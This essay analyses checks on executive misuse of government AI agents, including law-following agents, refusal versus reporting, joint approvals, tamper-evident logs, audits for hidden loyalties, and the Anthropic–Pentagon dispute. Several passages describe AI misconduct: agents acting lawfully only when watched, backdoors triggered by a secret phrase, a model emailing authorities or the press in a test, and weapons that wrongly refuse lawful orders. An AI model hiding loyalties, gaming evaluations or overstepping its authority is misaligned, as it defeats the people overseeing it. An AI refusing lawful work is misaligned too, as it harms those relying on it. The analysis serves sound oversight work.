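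*Law-Following AI* uses an invented case to show how victims could also lose their remedy. A prisoner will go blind without a daily medicine. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine. Under present US law, the prisoner could sue the warden for his injury, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner could not sue it, because the statute allows suits only against persons. He also could not sue the medical staff, because the agent had deceived them, or the state, because it has strong legal immunity.

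O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents pass a set test of obedience to law before deployment. They are most concerned about agents used for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons. O'Keefe and colleagues add that courts could cancel orders issued by an agent that fails the standard, and that Congress could let people harmed by such agents sue the federal government.

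The design could fail without anyone noticing. An agent might behave lawfully only while testers were watching, or drop its objections when somebody typed a secret phrase. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list both among the problems researchers would have to solve. An official could also hide an illegal task by dividing it up. If one program picked out the president's critics and a hundred agents each audited one of them, each agent would be given what looked like an ordinary audit.

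Too much caution is also dangerous. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues mention a weapon that endangers the soldiers who depend on it by wrongly refusing to engage a lawful target. They also warn that agents applying every rule to the letter could make rarely enforced laws much harsher than legislators intended.

### Refusing or reporting

An AI agent that receives an illegal order from an official could refuse it, report it, or do both. Refusing prevents the harm, at least until the official finds another agent or a person who will obey. Obeying and reporting leaves the victim unprotected but creates evidence, and it causes less disruption than refusing if the agent has misunderstood the law.

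Government AI agents will sometimes misjudge whether an order is legal. Suppose they receive a million orders a day, of which ten are illegal, and wrongly classify one lawful order in a thousand as illegal. They would then object to about 1,000 lawful orders a day. An official can ask a lawyer to review an order that an agent refused, but nobody can take back an email that an agent sent to a journalist. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing in an invented scenario when it had email access and had been told to act boldly.

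An agent should probably refuse an order that is clearly illegal and would cause grave or irreversible harm. In doubtful cases it could carry out the order. Either way, it should report the order to a body that the legislature has named in advance and take no further action of its own. That body must be protected from the people it investigates. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal departments, on a single night in January 2025.

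### When the law is disputed

Officials and courts often disagree about what the law is, and an AI agent has to act before they settle the question. It could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule. That ties its decisions to those of human judges, provided its predictions ignore the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind a president never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

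The American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch. If an agent had to accept them, a president could get it to treat an order as lawful by having his lawyers say so. If it could reject them, he might argue that Congress had taken away part of his constitutional authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good answers to that argument but want further work on it.

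Emergencies make the problem worse because they change the law quickly. An emergency declaration may legalize a search that was illegal hours earlier. A law-following agent would accept a valid emergency power even if the power was unwise. But it could make a sunset clause more effective by ceasing to use the power on the day it expired, without waiting for a lawsuit. If the president then claimed to have extended the power by his own order, the agent would again have to choose between him and the legislature.

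Giving judges the final word creates a different concentration of power, since a single ruling by one judge could change the behaviour of every government agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such cases first. They also cite a proposal in *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, that military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This works only while there are enough human soldiers. If machines have replaced most of them and the AI stands aside, whoever still commands a few armed people would decide the outcome.

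### Several approvals and a lasting record

Requiring several people to approve a dangerous use of AI restrains an official who acts alone. The rule could apply when an agency wants to search many people's records, send armed drones into a city, or change the instructions and safeguards of a government model. Those instructions and safeguards need the most protection, because someone who can rewrite them can remove the other limits. Forethought recommends a similar rule for armies, under which no one person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

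Approvers can check the person giving an order only if they may refuse it on its merits. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but their task is to confirm that the order is genuine. The president alone decides whether to give it, so the two-person rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a rogue president.

How well an approval requirement works also depends on who can replace the approvers. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, all on the same evening.

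Suppose each person a president might appoint has a 30% chance of approving an abuse. If he can replace anyone who refuses, the chance that at least one of the first five will approve is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If he needs the consent of two people he cannot dismiss, and they decide independently, the chance that both approve is 0.3², or 9%. Handpicked loyalists would be well over 30% likely to approve, which strengthens the case for having a court or the opposition choose the approvers.

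During an attack, as with an emergency shutdown order, one official could act first but would need the other approvers to agree within hours. Joint approval should be required for only a few uses, because approvers may stop reading what they sign, especially if hundreds of requests arrive each week.

A log of every request and approval lets others find abuses later. To keep officials from rewriting it, the software can add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A forger could recalculate all the later codes, so the system should send the newest code every hour to a court and the legislature, whose copies would expose the forgery. But the log doesn't cover anything officials do on a separate system, and it is useless if nobody with the power to act reads it.

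### Examining models for hidden loyalties

A model could pass every test of lawful behaviour and still secretly serve someone. Researchers have built demonstration models whose real aims stay hidden until a chosen signal arrives. Forethought recommends that auditors check the model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties.

Questioning the model is the weakest of these methods. If the signal is a phrase of four words, each drawn at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a billion tests would cover only one in ten million of them. Training records can reveal more because they may show who added which material and when, although a conspirator in charge of the records could falsify them. Research on reading a model's internal workings may eventually help. For now, examiners can find a hidden loyalty but can't prove that a model has none.

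The agency that uses the model should not choose the examiners. The examiners should use tools that the model's developer did not make, because the same person could have corrupted both the model and the developer's tools. They should also record a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters so that anyone can check later that the model in use is the one they examined. They should repeat the examination after each update.

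These examinations mainly restrain developers, foreign spies and officials who tamper with a model in secret. They do little against a president who openly demands that government AI put his instructions first, because nothing is hidden.

### Equal access for those who check the executive

Legislators, judges and auditors can restrain an executive only if they can understand what it is doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability. If one side becomes far more capable, checks that used to be independent begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. Rost is writing about an imagined superintelligent authority, but a president whose staff had much better AI than everyone else would create a milder version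 of the same problem.

AI could help an overseer find abuses that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose a tax agency's AI selects 10,000 people for audit, including five because they oppose the president. An overseer who checks 300 cases at random has about a 14% chance of seeing any of the five. With AI as capable as the agency's, the overseer could read all 10,000 files and compare them with those of people the agency didn't select.

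Legislatures have had their own experts before. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, during a conflict with Nixon over spending, so that it would no longer depend on the president's figures. But in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science, to save about $20 million a year.

For equal access, courts and opposition parties would need more than a subscription. They would need their own contracts, hardware and technical staff, because if an opposition party used a system run by the executive, officials could read its questions and learn its plans. Auditors would also need a legal right to the agency's data, since even the best model can't analyse records it doesn't have.

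Auditors need a model that reads and reasons as well as the executive's, but they could do without its skill at designing weapons or breaking into networks. Leaving out those abilities limits the risk of leaks and misuse. A small team with security clearances could examine them in the executive's model on the legislature's behalf.

### Banning particular uses

Some uses are so dangerous that a legislature might ban them no matter who approves them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He thought fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions had legitimate uses but needed strict safeguards, because a handful of people might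 command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

A ban is easier for officials, judges and AI agents to apply than a general duty to be proportionate, but what it prevents depends largely on its definitions. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. An agency could do this to millions of people without violating a ban that covered only intercepted communications. Amodei therefore supports new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

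Governments also exempt themselves from bans where they most want to use the banned technology. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Agencies can also get around a ban by renaming a programme. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that would have searched huge numbers of records for signs of terrorism, but parts of the work continued at intelligence agencies under other names. A ban should therefore describe the activity instead of naming a programme, forbid any agency to spend money on it, and cover purchased data.

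### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to impose two such bans by contract. By the company's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then in September insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It had a $200 million contract at stake, signed in July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

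Amodei defended the two limits in a public statement in February 2026. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

The government went well beyond cancelling the contract. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth formally designated it a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. This stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

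Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. She concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

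On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

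Much of the case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in the statute. Anthropic reads the law as aimed at hostile foreign suppliers who tamper with products. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, which nearly every software supplier does. It also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow some required procedures was harmless, because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Under that reasoning, the more determined an official is, the easier it becomes to excuse the lack of a hearing.

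The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request. A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

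On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

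If the ruling stands, it also threatens AI that refuses unlawful orders. A supplier that builds such refusals into its model has controlled what the model will do, in the majority's sense of control. The Pentagon could call the model a risk whenever the model refused an order that Pentagon lawyers considered legal. Suppliers would be much better protected if Congress required the refusals.

### What other laboratories accepted

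Within hours of Hegseth's announcement in February, the Pentagon had a replacement in OpenAI, which said it had agreed terms for classified work. OpenAI says its contract allows all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says that the models stay on cloud servers, that it keeps control of its safety systems, and that its cleared staff stay involved.

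Critics pointed out that the contract tied these limits to existing law, which permits a good deal of surveillance. OpenAI then obtained an amendment that forbids deliberate monitoring of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted an "all lawful use" standard, and Google reportedly did so later in the spring.

On paper, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, which supports the suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic for being a critic. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI had accepted the government's right to decide within the law and added technical safeguards without claiming a veto. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this difference matters in practice, because they can't see how the models are used in classified work.

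### Whether a supplier should have a say

A supplier can act as a check on the state because it sees requests that the public never will, and it can act before any harm occurs, whereas a court usually acts afterwards. A refusal can be useful even if it isn't final. Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon argue in public and in court about uses it might otherwise have settled in a private negotiation.

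The objection is that nobody elected Amodei. Voters choose a government to decide how to defend the country, but a company that controls an essential tool could impose its own foreign policy. Its executives might refuse to help a government they dislike, or give in to pressure from a large foreign customer. An officer under fire also needs to know that his equipment will work, and can't wait for a company to interpret its usage policy.

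This objection is strong against a company that secretly changes a model after selling it, or one that has no competitors. It is weaker against Anthropic, which stated its limits openly and whose refusal left the Pentagon free to buy from a competitor the same day. Elected officials have no general right to any company's help, and a majority of voters can't authorise them to break the constitution.

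The case for Anthropic's limit on surveillance is stronger than the case for its limit on weapons. The military is better placed than a software company to judge whether a weapon is reliable enough, although it should listen to the people who built the model. With surveillance, the danger comes from the agency using the model. Citizens it watches in secret can't object, so it is useful for someone else to be able to.

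The supply-risk designation did more damage than the end of the contract. Governments routinely change suppliers, but the Pentagon also told its contractors not to use the company's product in their Pentagon work. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A small supplier would probably give in before reaching a court. Congress could prevent this by letting the Pentagon reject any product for its own use, while reserving the designation for suppliers that deceive it or serve a foreign power.

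### A leader who replaces staff and suppliers

The hardest test for all of these checks is a head of government who is willing to dismiss anyone who resists.

| Check | How he could get round it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following agents | Have them retrained, or buy obedient ones | Congress's refusal to pay for untested agents |
| Several approvals | Dismiss those who refuse | Approvers whom he cannot dismiss |
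| Lasting records | Act on a separate system | Copies already held by courts and legislators |
| Loyalty examinations | Shut out the examiners | Findings on earlier models, and a visible refusal |
| Equal access | Cut budgets or threaten suppliers | Models and hardware that others already own |
| Bans on particular uses | Reinterpret the law or declare an emergency | Lawsuits, and prosecution under a later government |
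| Suppliers' limits | Change supplier, or blacklist the one that refuses | Delay and publicity |

Forethought expects technically enforced terms of service and outside oversight to last relatively well, because no leader can remove them alone. But in the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth could stop the Pentagon from using Claude even though he could not remove Claude's restrictions. Suppliers' limits would hold only if every company with a good enough model kept the same ones. That is unlikely without a law, since any company that dropped the limits would win the contracts.

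Equal access to AI may be the check that lasts longest, because others then run working models themselves. A president can stop sharing new models, but he can't easily recall one that the legislature runs in its own building. That model will fall further behind as the president's models improve, however, and it gives the legislature knowledge but no means of force.

These checks depend partly on how many people the state still employs. AI agents that follow the law, outside approvers and good records give a police officer or soldier better grounds for refusing an illegal order, and somewhere to take the evidence. If a leader has already replaced the police and the army with machines that obey him, the checks would mostly document what he did. A legislature could therefore set a minimum number of human officers for units that use force at home, and require the army and the police to buy AI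 from different suppliers.

A check can also work by delaying a leader. Nixon got the special prosecutor investigating him dismissed in one evening, but the public reaction forced him to accept another, and he resigned less than ten months later. A leader who had to retrain the AI agents, replace the approvers and find new suppliers would give opponents more time and more warnings than one who needed only to give an order.

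Forethought argues that even powerful people have reason to support these limits while they don't know who will hold power next. A party that expects to lose an election some day should want to restrict the AI its opponents will inherit, but that reason disappears once its leader believes he can avoid losing.
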